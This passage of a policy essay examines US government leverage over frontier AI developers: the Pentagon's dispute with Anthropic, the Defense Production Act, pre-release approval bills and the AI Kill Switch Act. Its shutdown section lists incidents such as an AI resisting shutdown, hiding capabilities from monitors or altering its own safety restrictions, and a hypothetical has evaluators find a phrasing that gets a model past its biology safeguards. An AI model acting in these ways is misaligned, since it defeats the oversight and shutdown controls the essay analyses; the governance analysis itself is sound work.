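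This kind of pressure can work on a company that depends on military customers. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the court noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A developer with that much private demand can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, as Anthropic chose to do.

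The government could also demand the same clause in all its AI contracts. Hegseth had already ordered the department to include it in all of its own in January. In mid-2026, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described proposed terms that would let the government freely use any AI tool it procures. If every agency adopted such terms, developers would face a harder commercial choice, but they could still decline to sell.

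### What the Defense Production Act could require

Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have removed that option. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industrial production towards military needs. Section 101 lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts before its other work, and to accept such contracts if it is capable of performing them. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

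President Biden had already applied the act to AI developers, but only to obtain information. His October 2023 executive order used it to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An order to supply Claude could have taken several forms, and those requiring more engineering would have been harder to justify. The easiest to justify would have given the department priority over other customers, which is how officials ordinarily use the act. If Anthropic had been short of computing power, it might have had to serve military users before banks or software companies.

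Hegseth could also have ordered the existing Claude Gov without the two contractual restrictions. Anthropic would not have had to change any software, because those restrictions were promises by the customer. But Commerce Department regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were such terms, since they had been in the department's usage policy from the beginning. The government could have replied that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price and delivery, or it could have amended the regulation, because the exception does not appear in the statute. The government's case would have been respectable but far from certain.

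Even with the clauses deleted, Claude's training might still have led it to refuse an autonomous strike, and the department would then have needed a different model. Another exception in the regulations lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could have cited this exception against an order to retrain Claude, because it has never sold a version trained for autonomous killing.

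The government could have answered that the act defines services broadly enough to include work needed to develop a critical technology, and that Anthropic, which already trains special models for government customers, is plainly "capable" of training another. It could also have cited Trump's use of the act in March 2020, during the pandemic, to have General Motors make ventilators, which the company did not normally produce. However, General Motors was already preparing to make them with a ventilator company, so the order did not test whether the act can force an unwilling firm to create a new product.

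Retraining therefore seems the weakest use of the act. A judge might well want clearer words from Congress before letting officials dictate how a company designs its product. An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce, because the act excludes contracts of employment and so would not let the president order individual engineers to stay in their jobs. If the retrained model still refused some tasks or performed badly, the department would struggle to tell whether the engineers had tried and failed or had not tried hard.

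Lin noticed that the two threats contradicted each other. An order under the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats are consistent if Hegseth mainly wanted leverage in the negotiation, but that explanation makes the official finding of a security risk less convincing.

### Apple's refusal in 2016

The American government had tried before to compel a technology company to write software. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used, but could not keep guessing the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. In February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to create software that would disable the erasure feature and let the FBI try passcodes quickly.

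Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their jurisdiction. The government's main precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, a 1977 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from certain lines. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the order burdened it, and whether the FBI needed its help.

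Apple refused to write the software and asked Pym to withdraw the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, a small expense for the company, but it objected mainly on principle. Apple argued that, unlike the telephone company, which had used existing equipment, it would have to create something it considered dangerous, and that other investigators would then ask for the same tool. It also argued that Congress had never given courts this power, and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The Justice Department answered that the order concerned a single phone, that Apple could keep the software on its own premises, and that a company should not be able to put evidence beyond the reach of a valid warrant.

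No appeals court settled the question. In late March the FBI announced that it had opened the phone with outside help, and it dropped the request. A month earlier James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, had refused a similar request in a drug case. The government wanted Apple to extract data from an older iPhone. Apple had often done this for investigators before, but Orenstein held that the All Writs Act did not authorise the order. The government also got into that phone without Apple's help.

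The Apple dispute offers a developer some support but little legal authority. Officials would have a firmer legal basis against an AI developer than they had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president make companies accept contracts. But they would also be asking for more, since Apple would have written one tool to obtain evidence from one phone, whereas a developer might have to produce a new version of its main product and keep supporting it in use. The government also had alternatives in both disputes. The FBI found a contractor instead, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had raised no such concerns.

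### Who should decide what a military model will do?

The first argument for the department is that voters can elect and remove the president and Congress, who together decide how the military fights and what surveillance is legal, but have no such power over Amodei. Allowing "all lawful uses" still leaves every legal limit in place, and courts and officials still interpret those limits. A commander who used models from five developers, each with its own forbidden uses, might have to consult five companies' lawyers before an operation. The risk is worse if a restriction is trained into the model, because a soldier may learn of it only when the model refuses.

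This is a strong argument against giving a supplier any say once an operation is under way, but a weaker one for compulsion. Elected control means that the government decides what the military does, and Anthropic's refusal left the government free to carry out all of its decisions with other companies' models or its own.

Anthropic's best argument is based on its knowledge of its own product. The company had tested Claude and believed that it would make lethal mistakes if it chose targets alone. We normally want an engineer who thinks a part will fail in a particular use to say so and refuse to sell it for that use. A developer that risks being labelled a national security threat for doing this may keep its doubts to itself. The department had also used Claude under the same restrictions without complaint and had given the company a top secret facility clearance.

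That reasoning supports the refusal on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about Claude's error rate, but it has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should permit, so its refusal on surveillance has to rely on a business's ordinary freedom to turn down work it considers wrong. That freedom is valuable, partly because people inside and outside government may disagree about what is lawful, and a refusal can make the question public.

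Both arguments depend on whether the government can get a model from another source. If a single company had the only model capable of stopping a serious attack, its refusal would come close to a veto over national defence, and the case for compelling supply would be much stronger. In early 2026 no developer was in that position. Even if every frontier developer had refused, the department's own engineers could have retrained an open-weight model, though it would have been somewhat weaker.

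## How would a requirement of approval before release work?

Under a requirement of approval before release, a developer may not deploy a model until a public authority, or a body it recognises, has cleared the model. The two main frontier AI bills in Congress would require less. One would bar developers from releasing a model if they refused to take part in government testing. The other relies on outside assessments and emergency orders. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but its detailed plan leaves legislators to decide how.

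### What each proposal would let an official do

On 10 June 2026, two days before the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for frontier AI similar to those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify American aircraft. An outside body would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei had preferred disclosure laws in 2023 and 2024, when it was hard to know what form the dangers would take and a premature law might have missed them. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have since shown that the dangers are real.

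The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more tentative. It would make outside evaluation compulsory but offers the power to block models only as a set of options. In the main one, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer or the evaluator had found that the models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

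The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The framework does not require every model to be cleared before release. An outside evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer must publish at least every six months. A developer could release a model a week after one report, and the next review might be months away. The essay's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter system.

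In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that comes closer to a licence in form. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part and handed over the materials officials requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose system did very badly in the tests would receive a report on the risks and could still release the system.

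Officials might still use the programme to delay a release. The bill doesn't define participation or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests, so an official could keep asking for more material and argue that the developer had not yet complied.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Most of the bill concerns disclosure and audit. The largest developers would need continuing assessment by a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This assessor would recommend corrections and give an opinion on the company's response. A developer that hired no assessor or misled officials would face penalties, but the bill has no express penalty for openly declining a recommendation.

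Under the bill, an official could forbid a release only by emergency order. The commerce secretary could issue one to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary might not have to show that harm was close, because the bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material.

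The bill would also stop states from requiring certification or other approval before release. Trahan began rewriting it after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would displace only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of these changes would require approval before release. Obernolte has not agreed to them, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

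The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan published in early June. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, the draft would ask large developers to keep the government informed about their frontier models and to plan for the most severe harms. CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp noted that it would also block state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft probably contained no general power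 to block a release. Six days after its publication, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

| Proposal | Could an official forbid a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Yes, if outside tests show an unacceptable risk | Not a bill |
| Anthropic's framework | Optional, and only after a listed violation | Not a bill |
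| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Only if the developer does not take part in testing or supply materials | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025, with no further action by June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Only by emergency order | Sent to two House committees on 23 July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Great American AI Act | Apparently not; mainly disclosure and planning | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |

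The committee records come from LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Which models, and which dangers

An approval law first has to define which models need approval. Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Risk Evaluation Act covers anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations, regardless of income. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold, but it requires licensed assessors only for companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

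Suppose a start-up has raised $900 million, earned almost nothing and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The Risk Evaluation Act would require it to join the testing programme, the FRONTIER Act would require only basic reports, and Anthropic's proposal would not cover it. A rich company that needed only 5 × 10^25 operations to build an equally capable model would fall under Anthropic's proposal alone.

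Whoever can change the threshold also has considerable power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so developers of cheaper models would stay outside the law until Congress amended it. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities.

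The law must also define when a changed model needs a new review. Reviewing every update would give the agency more trivial filings than it could handle, but if only a new product name counted, a developer could make large changes to an approved model without a new review. Anthropic's rule for publishing a new system card (a report on a model's tests and behaviour) would be a sensible trigger for approval. It applies when a model for general access is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one.

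A statute's list of dangers limits the reasons an official can give for refusing approval. Amodei names cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The Risk Evaluation Act would have officials test for many more, including "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". If Congress later let officials refuse approval based on that list, they could hold back a model because it might put people out of work.

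Evaluators also need to know whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic wants them to judge the risk with safeguards active. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because customers can't switch the filters off. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testing without safeguards is more useful.

### Who tests, and who decides

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their fees. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could also demand a frontier model's code, training data and weights. That would reduce the developer's knowledge advantage, but it would also give the government its own copy of the model, which spies could steal.

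Private evaluators may be easier to find, but a developer can choose the most lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would encourage caution, although the bill would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

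The standard for approval is harder to write. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk with any confidence, so the decision would often depend on who has the burden of proof. In an uncertain case, the model would be kept off the market if the developer had to show that it was safe enough, but allowed through if the agency had to show that it was too dangerous.

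Proposals differ in how much an evaluator's report can affect the final decision. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, the evaluator could not block a deployment. Under Anthropic's framework, an alarming report would only let the agency act, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) overstates the auditors' role when it describes Amodei as giving them "effective veto power".

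A favourable report might matter more, because one of the framework's optional safeguards would prevent the agency from seeking a remedy based on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both found the risk acceptable, officials who disagreed could act only if they found a defect in the process. This would protect the company from arbitrary officials, but the public would depend heavily on the evaluator.

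### One model in a 30-day review

Suppose Congress passes a law stricter than any of these. It forbids a covered developer from releasing a model until an agency approves it, and it gives the agency 30 days to decide. Marlow, an invented company, wants to offer a hosted model called Tern.

On day 1, Marlow files its test results, a description of its safeguards and its release plan. The agency has until day 5 to decide whether the file is complete. If it can reject files as incomplete without limit, it can delay its decision well past the 30 days.

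Two evaluators start work on day 6. On day 14, one finds a phrasing that gets Tern to correct mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. It works in 3 of 40 attempts. Marlow installs a new filter on day 17, and the evaluators' next 200 attempts all fail. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

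The new filter has also changed the product. If the change restarts the 30 days, Marlow has a reason to delay improvements until after approval. If it doesn't, the agency must rule on a version that the evaluators have tested for only a few days. A short extension for retesting seems better than either.

On day 24, the agency's staff recommend approving Tern on three conditions: Marlow keeps the weights private, lets only vetted customers retrain the model, and reports any serious bypass within 72 hours. Marlow objects that the restriction on retraining will drive away business customers, but accepts it on day 29 because contesting it would take months. The agency approves Tern the next day. By then it has changed the filter, the customers and the terms of access without refusing anything.

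Suppose the agency is short of staff and has not decided by day 30. If silence counts as approval, Marlow can release Tern regardless of what the unfinished tests might have shown. If silence counts as refusal, the agency can stop a release without giving a reason, and Marlow may have no decision to appeal.

American drug law first treated a regulator's silence as consent and later required explicit approval. Under a 1938 act, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. Kelsey's case is a good argument against treating silence as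 consent, but it also shows how easily a determined official can get around a deadline. For AI, a law could let the agency extend the review once, with written reasons, while the developer offers the model to a few trusted partners.

If the agency refuses Tern outright, Marlow needs a quick appeal more than a generous one, because winning after six months is worth little if competitors have released two better models in the meantime. One option in Anthropic's framework would put the burden of delay on the state. The agency would have to sue, and only an imminent catastrophe would justify a temporary restriction before the court ruled.

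The FRONTIER Act favours the state at the start. A provisional emergency order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the commerce secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The provisional order lapses within 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it on current facts. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks in June, so under this bill the episode could have passed without ordinary court review. But Anthropic would have had a right to see the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order.

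How long an approval lasts also depends on the rules for revoking it. On day 75, a researcher publishes a technique that defeats Tern's filter. If the agency can revoke approval at will, it can threaten Marlow for as long as the company sells the model, and customers can't safely build on it. If revocation requires fresh proof and a full hearing, attackers may have months to use the technique. The law could let the agency suspend access briefly on new evidence, then require it to prove its case. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that no longer stands by a favourable finding must report the change within seven days, which would be a useful early warning here.

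### The objections

Any review can delay useful models. If a model can help a hospital find and repair flaws in its software, a month's wait leaves the hospital exposed for longer. The length of the delay depends partly on when the review starts. OpenAI took 27 days to go from warning about Astra's possible cyber capabilities to releasing the model to selected organisations. A 30-day review alongside the company's own tests would have added only a few days, while one that began afterwards would have doubled the wait. Thirty days may also be too short to study a model's more subtle behaviour, so a law that minimises delay will sometimes lead to superficial reviews.

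Critics also suspect that large developers want rules their rivals can't afford to follow. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic seemed to want regulation to protect its lead, though he admitted this was hard to prove. The company was also preparing to go public, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, so it had a financial interest in keeping that lead.

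The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic's thresholds would catch only a small number of companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsors similarly argue that it lets "smaller innovators" concentrate on building technology.

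This answers the objection for a company with twenty employees, but not for the challenger most likely to threaten a leading developer. Such a challenger may spend $1.2 billion a year on research and have little revenue. It would need the same evaluations as a company fifty times its size, and if qualified evaluators were scarce, the leaders might already have booked them. Publicly funded testing and a guaranteed place in the queue would help. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, which somewhat weakens the suspicion about its motives, and the rules it proposes would bind Anthropic too.

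An administration could also use an approval power for political ends, clearing a friendly company's model in a week while repeatedly finding problems with a critic's. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which one federal judge found to be retaliation for its speech, makes this a practical concern. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and would let developers ask a court for a fast review. These rules would probably stop blatant discrimination, but they would be less effective against an official who asked one company more questions than others.

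However, developers already face political pressure without an approval law. Lutnick withdrew two models without publishing criteria, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after an informal request. A statute with deadlines, written reasons and appeals could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now, provided it also stopped them from restricting models informally. To that end, the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to evade the rule by giving a different reason for the restriction.

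The immature tests are a more serious problem, because fair procedures can't make up for bad measurements. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology similarly finds that policymakers have yet to create most of what OpenAI's scheme would need, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. An agency with poor tests may block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval could make customers less careful.

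Supporters can reply that tests improve when the law creates a demand for them. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, which follows this approach, the energy secretary would collect test results and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly with licences. That seems better than starting with a pass mark nobody can defend, but officials could not refuse a dangerous model in the meantime. A law could give them an interim power to refuse models only for the clearest results, such as repeated, expert-level help with a biological weapon.

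Developers of open-weight models would have the most to lose. Because revoking approval can't recall published weights, a cautious official would demand much stronger evidence than for a hosted model and might never be satisfied. Universities and small companies that rely on free models would also suffer. The Risk Evaluation Act expressly counts an open-source release as deployment and also covers anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system, so a university that retrained a large enough downloaded model would apparently have to join the federal programme before publishing its version.

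A stricter standard for an irreversible decision is still reasonable. To keep it from becoming a ban, an agency could ask how much the new weights would add to what people can already do with available models. If a Chinese company had already published an equally capable model, refusing an American one would achieve very little. This test would allow most open-weight releases behind the frontier and restrict mainly those that would give everyone a new dangerous ability. In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional rule against prior restraint, which limits the government's power to stop speech in advance.

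### How far the comparison with aircraft and drugs holds

Aircraft, drugs and frontier models can all injure many people who cannot judge the product themselves. In each case, a few wealthy companies make the most advanced versions and need access to a large market. These similarities support the principle of requiring approval before release. Boeing has more engineers working on its products than the government does, and Pfizer has more chemists, yet neither can lawfully sell a new airliner or medicine in the United States until an agency approves it.

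The comparison with aircraft certification is weaker when it comes to testing. The FAA expects manufacturers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a claim with known physics and decades of records, but AI evaluators have no comparable failure rate to work with. People also search for ways to misuse a model, so its risk can rise suddenly when someone publishes a new technique. The FAA also relies heavily on manufacturers' own staff to assess compliance, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

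Drug approval fits better in one respect, because the FDA weighs benefits against harms much as the FRONTIER Act would. But the FDA approves a fixed substance for particular conditions, based on trials in patients, whereas developers sell one model for thousands of purposes and may change it every week. Drug approval is also so slow that a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended. Amodei estimates that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems, and he argues in the same essay that regulators should speed up the process.

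A rule that applied only at release would miss the risks of a developer's internal use of a model. Regulators must approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers and a new drug before it reaches ordinary patients, but a model can write its developer's software and help train its successor months before release. The Risk Evaluation Act's ban on deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody, although a developer would have to join the testing programme once it began training. The FRONTIER Act includes internal use in both its assessments and its emergency orders, so in this respect it would reach further than a law based on aircraft approval.

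## How would a power to order an emergency shutdown work?

Under an emergency shutdown power, an official orders a developer to limit or switch off a model that is already running, and the developer's own staff carry out the order. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is devoted to this power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after certain incidents. By late October it had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, but was still in committee, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it by then.

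### Who would need an off switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

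If the $500 million in revenue has to come from one particular model, the bill would not cover the newest models for at least their first months. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models would avoid this, and the secretary could probably decide by rule which revenue counts. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a company that used its models only internally.

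A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring more gradual measures, such as throttling (slowing) the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), lists throttling among the abilities companies must maintain. But the bill only requires the secretary to consider it, so the final rule could leave it out.

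A developer can easily meet the basic duty to shut down a model it hosts. Anthropic, for example, took less than five hours to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Disabling one dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model running is much harder, because it requires filters that people can't get around.

### From an incident to an order

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

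- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

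Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it could include a customer-service agent that closed complaints without resolving them because its training had rewarded short conversations. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

In another respect the power is narrow, because a prediction of harm is not enough to trigger it. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the secretary would have to wait for an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order based on risk. The bill might not have covered the two events that Lieu's office says it answers, the June withdrawal and the Hugging Face intrusion. In June, Amazon's researchers had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported a loss of control.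 Anadolu Agency points out that the intrusion might not have qualified because it began in a test.

Before issuing an order, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers and could not shut the model down itself, so it would have to verify compliance afterwards through an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. It would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order. A company that disobeyed would face daily fines.

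Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, but the model must stay off in the meantime. If the company applies at that deadline, the secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't respond. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, and the text doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's decision first. This court review is more generous to the company than the FRONTIER Act's, which would at first cover only constitutional objections. But the Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on a shutdown order, whereas orders under the FRONTIER Act expire.

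### Four questions about any stop

Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found few binding powers to order a stop. He argues that a working stop needs both a switch and a law that settles who may use it and when. He asks what can be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts.

The answers are simple for an escalator. A button stops the steps, anyone may press it, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. Even so, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

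The Kill Switch Act is strongest on who can order a shutdown. It would give that power to one secretary, while Korea's law lets the head of any central agency request a shutdown. The bill is less complete on what can be interrupted. It covers the model and people's access to it, but Perez notes that it has no measure for the servers on which other companies run their AI agents and sets no sequence for the measures it includes.

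The bill lists the incidents but sets no standard for proving that one has occurred. This matters most for concealment, since a system that successfully hides its actions leaves officials with little evidence. The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which could be far too late if an agent is still causing damage. The secretary can demand documents and testimony but first needs a reason to do so.

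Officials would also get most of their information from the developer. A bank or hospital that uses the model may see the first signs of trouble, but the bill gives it no formal role. Hugging Face, for instance, detected and stopped the July intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. A duty to investigate credible reports from customers and victims would help, but officials would still need the developer's records to find the cause.

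### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026 and developed his categories on 80 of them. Two language models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether something could have. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

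In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. An automatic cutoff inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their products in 76 cases, agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made the other 34.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, Perez recorded a legal gap if the technology for a stop existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and a technical gap if the technology still had to be built. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial disparities, and no institution was responsible for suspending it. One of his examples of a technical gap is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to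 distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

| Type of harm or system | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System with little or no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
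| System that acts autonomously | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row gives some support to the Kill Switch Act's duty to build and maintain a means of stopping, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. But the row is based on just 35 incidents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, which are closer to what the bill's sponsors have in mind.

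The 80% figure probably overstates how often dangerous systems keep running. People are less likely to report a harm that someone quietly prevented, and Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. For example, when a security robot hit a child in a California shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop.

The division into legal and technical gaps is less certain still. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez resolved the rest. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. He classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, a rule he acknowledges has a large effect on the result. Someone who thinks platforms can't reliably detect such content would call many of those gaps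 technical.

### Where an order loses its grip

An order that works on a hosted model would be much less effective after an open-weight release. Officials would have to reach the developer's own service, the sites that offer the files, the cloud companies that run the model for customers, and everyone with a private copy. Ordering the large sites and cloud companies to stop would make the model harder to find and more expensive to run, but officials would miss most private copies, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

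Officials can't easily check that someone has deleted a file, either. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the commission relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had deleted them. A sworn statement may be enough from one known company that fears a perjury charge, but after an open-weight release the government would need the same honesty from thousands of strangers, many of them abroad.

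The Kill Switch Act largely does not address this problem. It may not cover a developer that only publishes weights, unless a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. For a developer that both publishes weights and runs a hosted service, it is unclear whether the duty to be able to stop its technology extends to published copies. If it does, nobody could comply after an open-weight release, and the bill would in effect ban such releases by large companies. If the duty extends only to copies the company runs, a shutdown order would leave the published ones running.

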